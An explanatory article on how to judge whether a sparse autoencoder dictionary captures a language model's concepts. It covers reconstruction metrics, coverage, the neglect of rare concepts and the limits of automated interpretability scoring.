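# How to tell whether a sparse dictionary has captured a language model's concepts

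## What is a sparse dictionary, and what would it mean to capture a model's concepts?

A sparse dictionary is a set of directions that researchers use to break a language model's internal state into simpler parts. A language model is a neural network that predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) from the text before it. For each token, every layer computes a vector called an activation, often containing several thousand numbers. The activation carries information about the text so far, but people can rarely interpret its individual numbers. Using the dictionary, researchers rewrite the activation as a weighted sum of a few directions. Ideally, each direction stands for a concept that someone can name, such as French text, the Golden Gate Bridge or an error in a piece of code.

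Most dictionaries now come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs), small networks that learn to compress and rebuild a model's activations. The method caught on in 2023. A year later, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied it to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model from the AI company Anthropic. Enthusiasm then cooled. Two large comparisons in 2025 found that simpler methods beat SAEs at detecting concepts the researcher had picked in advance, and one found that they also beat SAEs at steering a model towards such concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, reply that SAEs are still good for finding concepts that nobody thought to look for. That use makes gaps in the dictionary a serious problem, because researchers can check whether it contains a concept they already know, but will not notice a missing concept if they rely on the dictionary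 to supply it.

### Directions and superposition

The reason for writing activations as sums of directions is the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a network represents a property of its input as a direction in the space of activations, so that an activation $x$ has the form

$$x = z_1 a_1 + z_2 a_2 + \dots + z_M a_M$$

where each $a_i$ is a direction and each $z_i$ is the strength of the corresponding property in the text. The best-known evidence comes from word vectors: take the vector for "king", subtract "man", add "woman", and the result lies close to "queen".

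How much of a model works this way is an open question. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong version of the hypothesis, in which all the properties a network uses are linear directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has counterexamples. For instance, GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B arrange the days of the week in a circle, which a single direction cannot represent. The weak version is hard to refute, but it offers little to rely on because each success covers only one property at one layer of one model.

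A space of $d$ dimensions has room for only $d$ mutually perpendicular directions. In a language model $d is often a few thousand, and a model that writes about chemistry, cricket and tax law presumably needs more concepts than that. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) showed how a network can store more features than it has dimensions. They trained tiny networks to represent five synthetic features in two dimensions. When the features were active all the time, the network stored the two most important ones in perpendicular directions and dropped the other three. When each feature was zero on 80% of inputs, the network stored four of them as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

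They call this arrangement superposition. It causes interference, which means that when one feature is active, its neighbours look slightly active too. This interference is manageable as long as few features are active at once. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) show in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that if at most $k$ of $m$ features are active on any input, on the order of $k^2 \log m$ dimensions are enough to store all $m$ and to read each one back, approximately, with a linear probe (a weighted sum of the activation's entries). Since $m$ enters only through its logarithm, the possible number of features grows exponentially with the size of the layer. A trained model may use much less than this capacity, so we can't infer the number of true features, the directions a model actually uses, from the size of a layer.

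### How a sparse autoencoder works

An SAE has two steps. The encoder turns the activation $x$ into a list of latent activations $f$, and the decoder turns $f$ back into an approximation $\hat{x}$:

$$f = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,x + b_{\text{enc}})$$

$$\hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}}\,f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. The SAE learns the matrices $W$ and the offsets $b$. Each unit of $f$ is a latent, and the matching column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is that latent's direction, written $d_i$ below. Together the columns form the dictionary. Its width, the number of latents, is usually many times the number of entries in $x$.

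With so many latents to spend, an SAE could rebuild $x$ in endless uninformative ways. The training loss therefore charges for using them:

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \lVert d_i \rVert$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which pushes most latents to zero on any given token. The penalty includes the length $\lVert d_i \rVert$ because the SAE could otherwise avoid it by making $f_i$ tiny and $d_i$ long, which would leave the reconstruction unchanged. (Other versions fix the length of every direction at one instead.) The number $\lambda$ sets how much reconstruction error to accept in exchange for sparsity, and nobody has a principled way to choose it. Because the penalty grows with the size of each latent activation, the SAE systematically underestimates the activations of the latents that do fire.

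L0, the average number of latents active on one token, measures sparsity. Templeton and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths of about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million, all with an L0 below 300. Width can overstate how many latents a dictionary uses. In the largest one, roughly 65% of the latents never fired on a sample of ten million tokens, so about 12 million were active.

Later sections refer to five variants:

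- A **ReLU SAE** is the design above, with a penalty on the size of latent activations.
- A **TopK SAE** keeps the K largest latent activations on each token and sets the rest to zero, so it needs no penalty.
- A **BatchTopK SAE** spreads the same budget over a whole batch of tokens, so some tokens can use more latents than others.
- A **JumpReLU SAE** learns a threshold for each latent and zeroes any activation below it.
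- A **Matryoshka SAE** must also reconstruct the activation from its first latents alone, which favours general concepts there.

Developers of new variants have mostly tried to improve reconstruction at the same L0. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) point out in *SAEBench* that developers optimise reconstruction accuracy and sparsity because no one has labels for a language model's internal features. Both are proxies for a quality that researchers cannot measure directly.

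### Three things "captured" can mean

People who call a dictionary good may have any of three claims in mind, and evidence for one often passes for evidence for another.

**Faithfulness** means that the reconstruction $\hat{x}$ is close to $x$, and that the model still works when $\hat{x}$ replaces $x$. The usual measures are explained variance and loss recovered. A dictionary can be perfectly faithful but useless, as in an extreme case that Karvonen and colleagues describe, an SAE with unlimited width and an L0 of 1. It could assign a separate latent to every activation the model produces and reconstruct each one exactly. It would then have a separate latent for each token of French text the model processed, and no latent for French in general.

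**Readability** means that each latent stands for one thing a person can describe. A dictionary with only ten clear latents would be readable but would miss nearly all of the model's concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that the strongest activations of their Golden Gate Bridge latent were essentially all on references to the bridge. This is good evidence about what that latent represents, but not about whether the dictionary covers other landmarks. They had more trouble testing whether a latent fires whenever its concept appears, partly because it is hard to generate an unbiased sample of texts about a concept.

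**Coverage** means that the dictionary represents every concept the model has. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs when asked, but Templeton and colleagues found latents for only about 60% of them in their widest dictionary. Checking whether the latents they found were readable would not have revealed this gap.

A reconstruction may contain information about a concept even if the dictionary has no latent for it. Templeton and colleagues note that a latent for large non-capital cities and another for places in New York State would together identify New York City. A definition of coverage therefore has to specify whether such a combination counts as capturing the concept.

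### Coverage as a fraction

Let $C$ be the set of concepts the model holds. For each concept $c$, let $s(c)$ be the score of the best latent, or the best small group of latents, at representing it, and let $\tau$ be the score that counts as good enough. Then

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{number of concepts in } C \text{ with } s(c) \ge \tau}{\text{number of concepts in } C}$$

The group of latents has to be small, because a large enough group can rebuild most of the activation, and then almost any concept passes. The formula doesn't specify the standard for passing, how much weight each concept gets, or which concepts are on the list.

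*A Testable Theory of Atomic Features* (Peng, Kleinberg and Garg, 2026) counts a true feature as recovered if some latent's direction is close enough to the feature's own, or if some latent fires on the right inputs. The true direction is unknown in a real model, but the second criterion can be checked with labelled text alone. The paper measures it with the F1 score, which combines precision (the share of the latent's firings that are correct) with recall (the share of the concept's occurrences on which it fires). Suppose a text has 1,000 French tokens, and a latent fires on 600 of them and on 200 tokens in other languages. Its precision is 0.75, its recall is 0.6 and its F1 is about 0.67. The dictionary then counts as having the concept of French if the F1 threshold is 0.5 but not if it is 0.8, so a coverage figure means little without its threshold.

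Weighting matters even more, because dictionaries tend to miss rare concepts. Templeton and colleagues found that chemical elements mentioned often in the training data almost always had a latent, while rarely mentioned ones did not. Peng and colleagues show theoretically that, under their assumptions, a growing dictionary picks up the most prevalent features first. Suppose a model has 1,000 concepts whose frequencies fall off as 1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on, and a dictionary holds only the 100 most frequent. Coverage is 10% if every concept counts equally and 69% if each counts in proportion to its frequency. The higher figure is useful for describing typical text, but the lower one is more relevant when looking for a rare and dangerous behaviour.

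### The unknown denominator

The list of concepts is hard to draw up because a concept can be present in the text without being present in the model. We therefore can't just list the concepts in the text and require a latent for each. Garg and colleagues define a feature as a function of the text alone. For example, whether a sentence is a question doesn't depend on which network processes it. A feature in this sense may or may not be recoverable from a network's activations. In the toy network of Elhage and colleagues, three of the five features got no direction when the features were always active. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) describes a toy model that treats all features as equally important, in which some features still end up with a representation of roughly zero length, depending on the data and the width of the model.

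Something similar may happen in real models. Lee and colleagues cite a study of GPT-J and OLMo 7B that found linear representations for relations between words that often occur together, such as a country and its capital, but none for rarer pairings, such as a company and its chief executive. A dictionary of OLMo 7B with no latent for the relation between companies and their chief executives might therefore be correct.

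Or the researcher may have looked for the wrong concept. Lee and colleagues describe a small GPT model trained on records of the board game Othello. Linear probes for whether a square held a black or a white stone reached only 62–75% accuracy, while probes for "my stone" against "your stone" reached 99% at the fourth of seven layers. The model represented the board relative to the player. A researcher who scored a dictionary on whether it contained "black stone" would have penalized it for lacking a concept that the model represents in another form.

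A model's behaviour is also imperfect evidence of which concepts a dictionary should contain. Claude 3 Sonnet can name every borough, so the knowledge is somewhere in the model. But Templeton and colleagues trained their dictionaries on one layer in the middle, and some of the boroughs missing from the dictionaries might not have been represented there. And any list of concepts people write will leave out those nobody has thought of. Elhage and colleagues give the example of a protein-folding model that discovers an important chemical structure unknown to chemists.

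Without further assumptions, the activations alone can't determine which concepts belong on the list. *A Unifying Framework for Unsupervised Concept Extraction* (Squires and Ravikumar, 2026) gives a small example in which activations take only two values, U and V, each half the time. One explanation has two equally common concepts, one that always produces U and one that always produces V. Another has a concept that is present three quarters of the time, producing U in two thirds of those cases and V in the rest, and a second concept that is present the remaining quarter of the time and always produces V. Both explanations predict the same data, but their concepts differ.

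Peng and colleagues prove that a set of directions is essentially unique if every activation is exactly a sum of at most $K$ of them, the directions do not overlap too much, and the inputs include sufficiently varied examples of every combination of $K$ directions. Under these assumptions, no exact dictionary can use fewer directions per input, and any exact dictionary with fewer directions in total must use at least twice as many on some input. These assumptions are strong. Real SAEs leave part of the activation unexplained, and circular representations, such as those of the days of the week, do not fit easily with one direction per concept. The theorem also does not prove that such a set exists in any given model. Peng and colleagues tested its consequences on two embedding models, which turn a whole text into a single vector, and the results were encouraging.

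Even if the set exists, its size is unknown, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. Templeton and colleagues had no estimate of how many features Claude 3 Sonnet contained and no way to tell when they had found them all. They thought it quite likely that they were short by orders of magnitude.

Nobody can directly compute the coverage of a real model's dictionary, so the available metrics are only indirect evidence. A simple way to check each metric is to imagine two dictionaries of the same model that are identical except that the second has no latent or small group of latents for some concept the model holds. The test is whether the metric would give the second dictionary a lower score.

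## Does accurate reconstruction show that the concepts are there?

Accurate reconstruction alone does not show that a dictionary has captured a model's concepts. If the dictionary lacks a concept that the model has, its reconstructions get worse on the tokens where that concept is active. But the usual fidelity scores are averages over ordinary text, so how far they fall depends on how often the concept occurs. For a rare concept, the drop is too small to notice.

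### How researchers measure reconstruction

The simplest measure is mean squared error (MSE), the average squared distance between an activation and its reconstruction:

$$\text{MSE} = \mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2$$

Here $\mathbb{E}$ means the average over tokens. The size of the MSE depends on the scale of the activations, which varies between models and layers. Researchers therefore usually divide it by the error they would get from guessing the average activation $\bar{x}$ every time. This gives the fraction of variance unexplained, and explained variance is the rest:

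$$\text{explained variance} = 1 - \frac{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \hat{x} \rVert^2}{\mathbb{E}\,\lVert x - \bar{x} \rVert^2}$$

A score of 1 means the reconstruction is perfect, and a score of 0 means it is no better than guessing the average. Definitions differ slightly. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), which compares dictionaries for a model trained on the board game Othello, puts the variance of the error in the numerator instead, so a reconstruction that was off by the same vector on every token would still score 1.

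Explained variance treats all directions in the activation alike, although the model's later layers may depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. A second group of measures therefore puts $\hat{x}$ into the model in place of $x$, runs the remaining layers and checks the predictions. The starting point is cross-entropy loss, the average of $-\log p$, where $p$ is the probability that the model gave to the actual next token. Let $H_{\text{orig}}$ be the model's normal loss, $H^*$ its loss with reconstructions, and $H_0$ its loss when zeros replace the activation (zero ablation). The increase $H^* - H_{\text{orig}}$ is called delta loss, and

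$$\text{loss recovered} = \frac{H^* - H_0}{H_{\text{orig}} - H_0}$$

Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the full set of predictions, with $p(v)$ as the original probability of each possible next token $v$ and $q(v)$ as its probability with reconstructions:

$$\text{KL} = \mathbb{E} \sum_v p(v) \log \frac{p(v)}{q(v)}$$

KL divergence picks up changes that cross-entropy misses. Suppose the model gives 50% to the correct next word, 40% to one wrong word and 10% to another, and the reconstruction swaps the probabilities of the two wrong words. The cross-entropy on that token is unchanged, but the KL divergence is about 0.42.

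Letting more latents fire usually improves all of these scores, so a score means little without its L0. Developers train several SAEs of the same width at different levels of sparsity and plot fidelity against L0. One design beats another if it reconstructs better at the same L0. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, point out two limits on this comparison. Reconstruction becomes trivial as the number of active latents approaches the number of entries in the activation. It is also unfair to compare dictionaries of different widths on MSE, because a wider one has more directions to choose from and can reach a low error more easily.

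The curve is also of limited use for comparing dictionary designs. Karvonen and colleagues tested dictionaries of about 65,000 latents on Gemma-2-2B. Below an L0 of 100, the designs differed clearly, with BatchTopK best and ReLU worst, but between 100 and 500 most were about equal. The researchers call the curve "necessary but not sufficient" for judging SAEs, partly because Matryoshka SAEs do slightly worse on it but better on several other tests.

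### Why 98% can be a bad score

Loss recovered uses a baseline that is very easy to beat. Researchers often place dictionaries on the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output. The baseline sets this stream to zero, which erases almost everything the model has computed about the text so far and sharply raises the loss.

Suppose a model's loss is 2.0 originally, 12.0 with zero ablation and 2.2 with reconstructions. Loss recovered is $(2.2 - 12.0)/(2.0 - 12.0)$, or 98%. Perplexity, which is $e$ raised to the power of the loss, is roughly the number of equally likely tokens the model is choosing between. It rises about 22%, from 7.4 to 9.0, which is serious damage to a language model. If the zero-ablation loss had been 7.0, the same damage would have scored 96%. Because the score depends on the zero-ablation loss, it is hard to compare across layers or models.

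Gao and colleagues ran into this problem with a dictionary of 16 million latents for GPT-4. It recovered 98.2% of the loss against zero ablation. They thought that figure was hard to interpret, so they also estimated how much compute it would take to train a language model with the same loss as GPT-4 running on the dictionary's reconstructions. It would take 10% of GPT-4's pretraining compute.

The two figures are compatible because loss falls slowly as compute grows. If loss across a family of models is proportional to $C^{-0.05}$, where $C$ is training compute (the exponent is only illustrative), cutting compute to a tenth multiplies the loss by $10^{0.05}$, or about 1.12. This would raise a loss of 2.0 to 2.24. With a zero-ablation loss of 12.0, 97.6% of the loss would still be recovered.

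The compute-equivalent measure gives a much better sense of the damage, but using it requires knowing how loss changes with compute in that family of models, and outsiders often don't know this. It doesn't measure coverage either. The GPT-4 result does not mean that the dictionary held 10% of GPT-4's concepts, because a smaller model and a large model running on reconstructions can have the same average loss while failing on quite different things.

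Dictionaries trained at different places in a model can explain similar fractions of variance but raise its loss by different amounts. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025), in *Gemma Scope 2*, trained dictionaries for every layer of Google's Gemma 3 models, which have 270 million to 27 billion parameters. Each layer has dictionaries for the residual stream and for the outputs of the attention block, which moves information between tokens, and the MLP block, which processes each token separately. The fraction of variance unexplained was roughly the same at all three places, but the residual-stream dictionaries raised the loss more. This is likely because the residual stream carries the combined output of all earlier layers, so an error there affects more than an error in one block's output.

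*Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a similar mismatch on Qwen3-4B. Explained variance was high for attention outputs and notably lower for MLP outputs in the middle layers, yet substituting the MLP reconstructions harmed the model's predictions less than substituting the attention ones. McDougall and colleagues fine-tuned a few of their dictionaries to reduce KL divergence as well as squared error, so that the latents would capture more of what the model uses to make predictions. This addresses the mismatch between the two kinds of score, but both are still averages over text.

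### Rare concepts hardly register

A hypothetical model has 1,000 concepts, all equally strong when active, and each concept's direction is at right angles to all the others. Each of the 100 common concepts is active on 5% of tokens, and each of the 900 rare ones is active on 0.01%.

Because the directions are perpendicular, their squared lengths simply add up. A concept that fires with probability $p_i$ and strength $s_i$ contributes $p_i s_i^2$ to the mean squared activation. With every strength set to 1, the common concepts contribute $100 \times 0.05 = 5$ and the rare ones $900 \times 0.0001 = 0.09$, for a total of 5.09. Now compare three dictionaries that represent each concept they contain perfectly:

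| Dictionary | Coverage | Mean squared activation kept | L0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 concepts | 100% | 100% | 5.09 |
| Only the 100 common concepts | 10% | 98.2% | 5.00 |
| All except two common concepts | 99.8% | 98.0% | 4.99 |

The dictionary that lacks 900 concepts gets a better score than the one that lacks two. Sparsity doesn't reveal the missing concepts either, since 900 extra latents add only 0.09 to L0. Dropping a single rare concept from the full dictionary lowers the score by about 0.002 percentage points.

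The example assumes equal strengths. In practice, concepts that are weak in the activation are at a further disadvantage because the error is squared, so a concept at half strength counts a quarter as much. A few very large activations can also dominate the error. *Qwen-Scope* (Qwen Team, 2026), which trained dictionaries for the Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 models, had to filter out activations with extremely large norms to keep training stable. Many of these came from the first token of a sequence.

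Downstream loss also gives little weight to rare concepts. Suppose that losing one of the rare concepts raises the model's loss by 3 units on every token where the concept fires, which cuts the probability of the right next token to a twentieth of what it was. The average loss over all tokens rises by only 0.0003. With the figures from the earlier example, loss recovered falls from 98% to 97.997%.

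Training a dictionary on much less data may lower the score only slightly. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained dictionaries on 5 million to 500 million tokens. On Gemma-2-2B, loss recovered was only modestly lower with 5 million tokens than with 500 million, and with 25 million it was nearly the same as with 500 million.

The latents changed far more. Ghosh and colleagues paired each latent with its closest counterpart in the dictionary trained on 500 million tokens. For BatchTopK dictionaries on Gemma-2-2B, only 2% of latents had a strict match after 5 million tokens, and 29% after 50 million. An unmatched latent doesn't necessarily mean a lost concept, since two dictionaries can divide the same information differently. But a researcher who stopped training when the reconstruction score levelled off would have stopped long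 before the latents stabilized.

Leaving out a rare concept also adds little to the SAE's training loss, because that loss is the same kind of average. Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried two remedies in *Decoding Dark Matter*. The first was to change the training text. They fine-tuned two copies of a 16,384-latent dictionary for Gemma 2B, one on general web text and the other on physics passages retrieved from the same web collection. They measured how many words from physics papers each dictionary represented, counting a word if it was among the ten that some latent most strongly promoted as the next token. At the same L0, the physics version represented a much higher proportion of the rare words. It also gave lower perplexity on physics text.

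The same method works for evaluation. If a researcher measures reconstruction only on text where a rare concept is common, the score becomes sensitive to that concept. But this only helps with concepts, or at least subjects, that someone has thought to test, so it doesn't show which other subjects the dictionary handles badly.

Their second approach was to change the average. In place of the mean loss over $N$ tokens, they minimised a tilted loss:

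$$\tilde{L} = \frac{1}{t} \log\left(\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} e^{\,t L_i}\right)$$

where $L_i$ is the SAE's loss on token $i$. When $t$ is close to zero, this is the ordinary mean, and as $t$ grows it approaches the loss on the worst token. If 9,999 tokens have a loss of 1 and one has a loss of 5, the mean is 1.0004, but the tilted loss with $t = 5$ is about 3.2. Muhamed and colleagues report that dictionaries trained this way were better at detecting concepts, while downstream perplexity stayed about the same. So on their evidence, a dictionary can get better at representing concepts without any visible improvement in the standard score. A tilted score has its own weakness, though, since the worst tokens may be odd outliers of the kind the Qwen Team filtered out.

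### Good reconstruction from useless latents

A dictionary can also reconstruct almost perfectly with latents that don't correspond to any concept. The extreme case is the dictionary mentioned earlier, with unlimited width and an L0 of 1. Gao and colleagues picture its latents packed densely in every direction and call the dictionary "completely structure-less and uninteresting".

A two-dimensional example shows how a dictionary can reconstruct activations accurately but fail to detect the concepts in them. Suppose the model stores two concepts along the perpendicular axes of a plane, and the dictionary has 360 latents spaced one degree apart. Only the best-fitting latent fires on each token. Some latent always points within half a degree of the token's mixture of concepts, so the reconstruction keeps at least 99.99% of the squared length. But when both concepts are present at equal strength,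 the latent at 45 degrees fires, and the latents at 0 and 90 degrees do not. The latent at 0 degrees would therefore miss the first concept whenever more than a trace of the second was also present.

On the trade-off curve, this dictionary would look better than the correct one, which has just two latents but needs both to fire when both concepts are present. Nobody could build the full version for a language model, because the number of latents needed grows exponentially with the number of dimensions. But the same incentive exists on a smaller scale. If two independent concepts often occur together, using a single latent for the combination reduces the number of active latents by one, and Karvonen and colleagues list this among the known problems with sparsity as a proxy. In tests on synthetic data, where researchers know the true features, some dictionaries also reconstructed well but recovered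 few of those features.

### What a poor reconstruction does show

A bad reconstruction score is still informative. The error is zero if every activation is a sum of the model's true features, the dictionary contains all of those features, and the encoder gives each one the right strength. A large error therefore means that at least one of these conditions fails. A dictionary that leaves 40% of the variation unexplained has not captured everything in the activations, even if its latents are readable.

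The score doesn't show which condition failed. If the dictionary is missing concepts, the size of the error doesn't show how many, since a 2% gap in the earlier example could mean two missing concepts or 900.

Gao and colleagues found signs that missing latents don't fully explain the reconstruction error. They fitted a formula to their GPT-4 dictionaries that predicts the normalised MSE from the width and the number of active latents, K. One term in the formula doesn't depend on width. At K = 32 it is about 0.20, so by their formula about a fifth of the variation would remain unexplained however many latents they added. This can't hold at every width, given the dictionary with latents in all directions, but it describes the range they were able to train. They suggest that activations may contain other kinds of structure or plain noise.

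In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) studied the part of the activation that a dictionary leaves unexplained. They tried to predict the error vector $x - \hat{x}$ from the activation $x$ with a linear map, using published dictionaries for Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B. If a dictionary has no latent for French, its error on French tokens should contain the French direction, at a strength that a linear map can predict from the activation. Missing concepts should therefore be in the predictable part of the error.

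About half of the error was predictable in this way, although the share ranged from 15% to 72% depending on the dictionary. The predictable part shrank as dictionaries got wider, as one would expect if wider dictionaries were picking up missing concepts. In the middle layers, at a fixed L0, the rest of the error stayed a roughly constant share of the total variation, however wide the dictionary was. Larger dictionaries also had high error on mostly the same tokens as smaller ones.

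Engels and colleagues then checked whether the unpredictable part also contained concepts for which the dictionary had no latent. They took a dictionary for Gemma 2 9B in which the two parts were about equal in size and trained a new SAE on each. The SAE for the unpredictable part left 59% of the variation unexplained, against 54% for the other, and an automated test rated its latents about five percentage points less interpretable. Both differences suggest that the unpredictable part contains fewer missing concepts, but neither is large, and an SAE could still explain about two fifths of the variation in that part.

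Some of the error might also come from the encoder, which could pick the wrong latents or give them the wrong strengths even when the dictionary contains the right directions. The reconstructions from the Gemma 2 dictionaries, for instance, were about 10% shorter than the original activations. To test the encoder's effect, Engels and colleagues kept the directions fixed and used a slower search to choose the latents and strengths for each token. This reduced the unexplained variance by only 3–5% and left the unpredictable part almost unchanged, which suggests that the encoder caused little of the error in these dictionaries.

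When Engels and colleagues added the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error back to the reconstruction, each improved the model's predictions roughly in proportion to its size, so the unpredictable part doesn't seem to be just noise that the model doesn't use. Earlier work by Wes Gurnee had suggested that SAE errors are unusually harmful, because they raised the model's loss more than random changes of the same size. Two follow-up studies found that this difference disappeared when the comparison used the direction between two real activations instead of a random one. The errors therefore seem to do about as much damage as other realistic changes of the same size.

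If the unpredictable part stays constant, widening a dictionary will lower the total error towards a floor. Near that floor, a dictionary that lacks thousands of rare concepts would have almost the same reconstruction error as one that has them all.

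## Do readable latents show that the concepts are there?

Readable latents show that a dictionary contains some concepts, but not how many it lacks. To measure readability, researchers take latents from the dictionary and test whether a written description can predict where each one fires, so the test leaves out any concept that has no latent. A latent can also score high while missing most cases of the concept in its description.

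### How automated interpretability works

A dictionary can have millions of latents, far too many for people to read through, so language models do most of the work. Researchers at OpenAI introduced the method in 2023 to describe single neurons, and it has since become standard for SAEs. Paulo, Mallen and colleagues (2024), in *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models*, built an open-source version. The process has five steps:

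1. **Choose the latents.** Researchers usually score a random sample.
2. **Collect text.** Paulo and colleagues ran 10 million tokens through the model and recorded where each latent fired and how strongly.
3. **Write a description.** A language model called the explainer sees 40 short passages with the firing tokens marked, and describes what they have in common. In one case the marked words included "return", "retreat" and "regression", and the explainer described them as words for movement or change, often with a sense of going back.
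4. **Predict.** A second language model, the judge, reads the description and some new passages. It predicts which of them make the latent fire.
5. **Score.** Researchers compare the predictions with what the latent did.

In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use in SAEBench, the new passages include some that activate the latent at various strengths and some random ones that don't activate it. The latent's score is the share of correct predictions:

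$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{number of passages the judge gets right}}{\text{number of passages in the test}}$$

The dictionary's score is the average over the sampled latents. The method is cheap enough to use on a large scale. Paulo and colleagues estimated that a million latents would cost about $200 to describe and about $6,000 to score on 100 passages each.

### Other tasks for the judge

The original test, simulation, is more demanding. The judge predicts how strongly the latent fires on every token, and the score is the correlation between predicted and actual strengths. This can cost about 30 times as much as simpler tests. Researchers have usually run it only on passages where the latent fires, so the score doesn't penalise a description that also fits many passages where the latent doesn't fire.

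Paulo and colleagues proposed several cheaper tasks. They also asked people to rate how well 81 descriptions fitted passages of text, and calculated the rank correlation between these ratings and each score:

| Method | What the scorer does | Correlation with human ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | Predicts the latent's strength on each token | 0.60 |
| Detection | Decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage | 0.59 |
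| Fuzzing | Decides whether the marked tokens are the ones where the latent fires | 0.69 |
| Surprisal | Checks whether the description makes a passage easier to predict | 0.34 |
| Embedding | Compares the description and the passage as vectors | 0.32 |

Detection and fuzzing catch different mistakes in a latent's description. Suppose a latent fires on "bank" only in passages about money, but its description is just "the word bank". The description identifies the right token, so it can score well on fuzzing, but it scores worse on detection if the test includes passages about riverbanks.

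All five methods look for a pattern in the text that activates the latent, but some latents are easier to understand from what they make the model write. Paulo and colleagues found a latent in Gemma 2 9B that made the model produce words about reputation, although its detection score was only 0.6. For such cases they proposed intervention scoring, in which researchers amplify the latent while the model writes and check whether a judge finds the description more likely after reading the output. Latents with low fuzzing scores did slightly better on this test than those with high ones. A low readability score can therefore mean that a latent's meaning is clearer from the model's output than from the text that activates it.

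### Scoring without descriptions or judges

A low score can also come from a bad description of a good latent, so Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Evaluating SAE interpretability without explanations*, replaced the description with an odd-one-out task. The judge sees five passages and has to find the one that does not activate the latent. On 56 latents from dictionaries for SmolLM2 135M, a small language model, people succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. The language model Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked the latents much as people did, with a correlation of 0.85.

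Gulko, Peng and Kumar (2025), in *CE-Bench*, removed the judge as well. They had GPT-4.1 write 5,000 pairs of stories on 1,000 subjects, with the two stories in each pair portraying opposites. In one pair, a supercomputer solves the world's problems while a useless device sits in a corner and can't add two numbers. The researchers average each latent's activation over each story, which gives two lists of numbers, $V_1$ and $V_2$. After some rescaling, they calculate two scores:

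$$\text{contrastive score} = \max |V_1 - V_2|$$

$$\text{independence score} = \max |(V_1 + V_2) - I_{\text{avg}}|$$

Here $I_{\text{avg}}$ is the average of $V_1 + V_2$ over all the pairs, and the maximum is over latents. The contrastive score is high if some latent responds very differently to the two stories. The independence score is high if some latent responds very differently to this subject than to the average subject. CE-Bench adds the two scores and subtracts a penalty that depends on the dictionary's sparsity.

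Across 48 dictionaries, CE-Bench ranked 77.3% of dictionary pairs in the same order as SAEBench's interpretability scores, compared with 50% expected by chance. The rank correlation was 0.71. These figures probably overstate the agreement somewhat, since Gulko and colleagues chose the size of the penalty to maximise it. Without the penalty, the figures were 70.1% and 0.55.

CE-Bench starts from a list of subjects, but it can still fail to detect a missing concept. It takes the maximum over all latents, so any latent that separates the stories can produce a high score. If a dictionary has no latent for computers, a latent for failure or gloom could still separate the story about the supercomputer from the one about the useless device. A missing concept lowers the score only if no other latent responds as strongly.

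### What the choice of passages can hide

Automated interpretability depends heavily on which passages researchers use. Suppose 1,000 of a million passages are about chess, and the explainer describes both latent A and latent B as "chess". Latent A fires strongly on all the chess passages and weakly on 9,000 passages about other games. Latent B fires on only 200 passages, all about chess.

The description predicts that each latent fires on all 1,000 chess passages and nowhere else. Scoring the description instead of the latent swaps precision and recall. The description's precision is the share of the 1,000 passages on which the latent fires, and its recall is the share of the latent's firings that fall on those passages.

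| | Latent A | Latent B |
|---|---|---|
| Passages where it fires | 10,000 | 200 |
| Chess passages where it fires | 1,000 | 200 |
| Precision of the description | 100% | 20% |
| Recall of the description | 10% | 100% |

Suppose the test has ten passages where the latent fires and ten random ones where it doesn't. If the ten firing passages are the strongest, they are all about chess, and latent A gets a perfect score. If they come evenly from the whole range of strengths, only one or so is about chess. The judge gets about 11 of 20 right, or 55%, which is hardly better than guessing.

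Sampling weak activations doesn't reveal what latent B misses, since B fires only on chess. The test would need to include chess passages on which B doesn't fire. Only 800 of the 999,800 passages where B doesn't fire are about chess, so only about one test in 125 would contain any. Latent B would almost always get a perfect score while missing four fifths of the chess passages. Testing on every passage wouldn't help either, because 800 errors in a million still give an accuracy of 99.92%. *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability* (2025) warns that accuracy can mislead because latents are inactive far more often than they fire.

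Descriptions of real latents can be too narrow or too broad. Paulo and colleagues found that descriptions written from only the strongest examples were better at ruling out passages where the latent was inactive, but missed more of its weaker activations. Showing the explainer examples of all strengths helped, though some descriptions then became too broad to be useful. In the odd-one-out task, people were right 78% of the time on the strongest activations, compared with 65% overall.

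In *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, Tian, Tian and Hu (2025) looked for latents like B. They gave a language model 15 passages that activated a latent and asked it to write ten similar ones. They defined the latent's sensitivity, an estimate of its recall, as the share of new passages that activated it. The prompt didn't include a description of the latent, so a bad description couldn't affect the result.

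Tian and colleagues applied this to a dictionary of about a million latents for Gemma 2 2B. Of the 1,347 latents with an interpretability score of at least 0.9, 82 fired on at most half of the new passages, and 23 of those fired on at most a fifth. The correlation between interpretability and sensitivity was only 0.24. They also checked that the new passages were similar to the originals. People judged 79% of the passages that failed to activate their latent to be indistinguishable from the originals, compared with 83% of the passages that did activate it.

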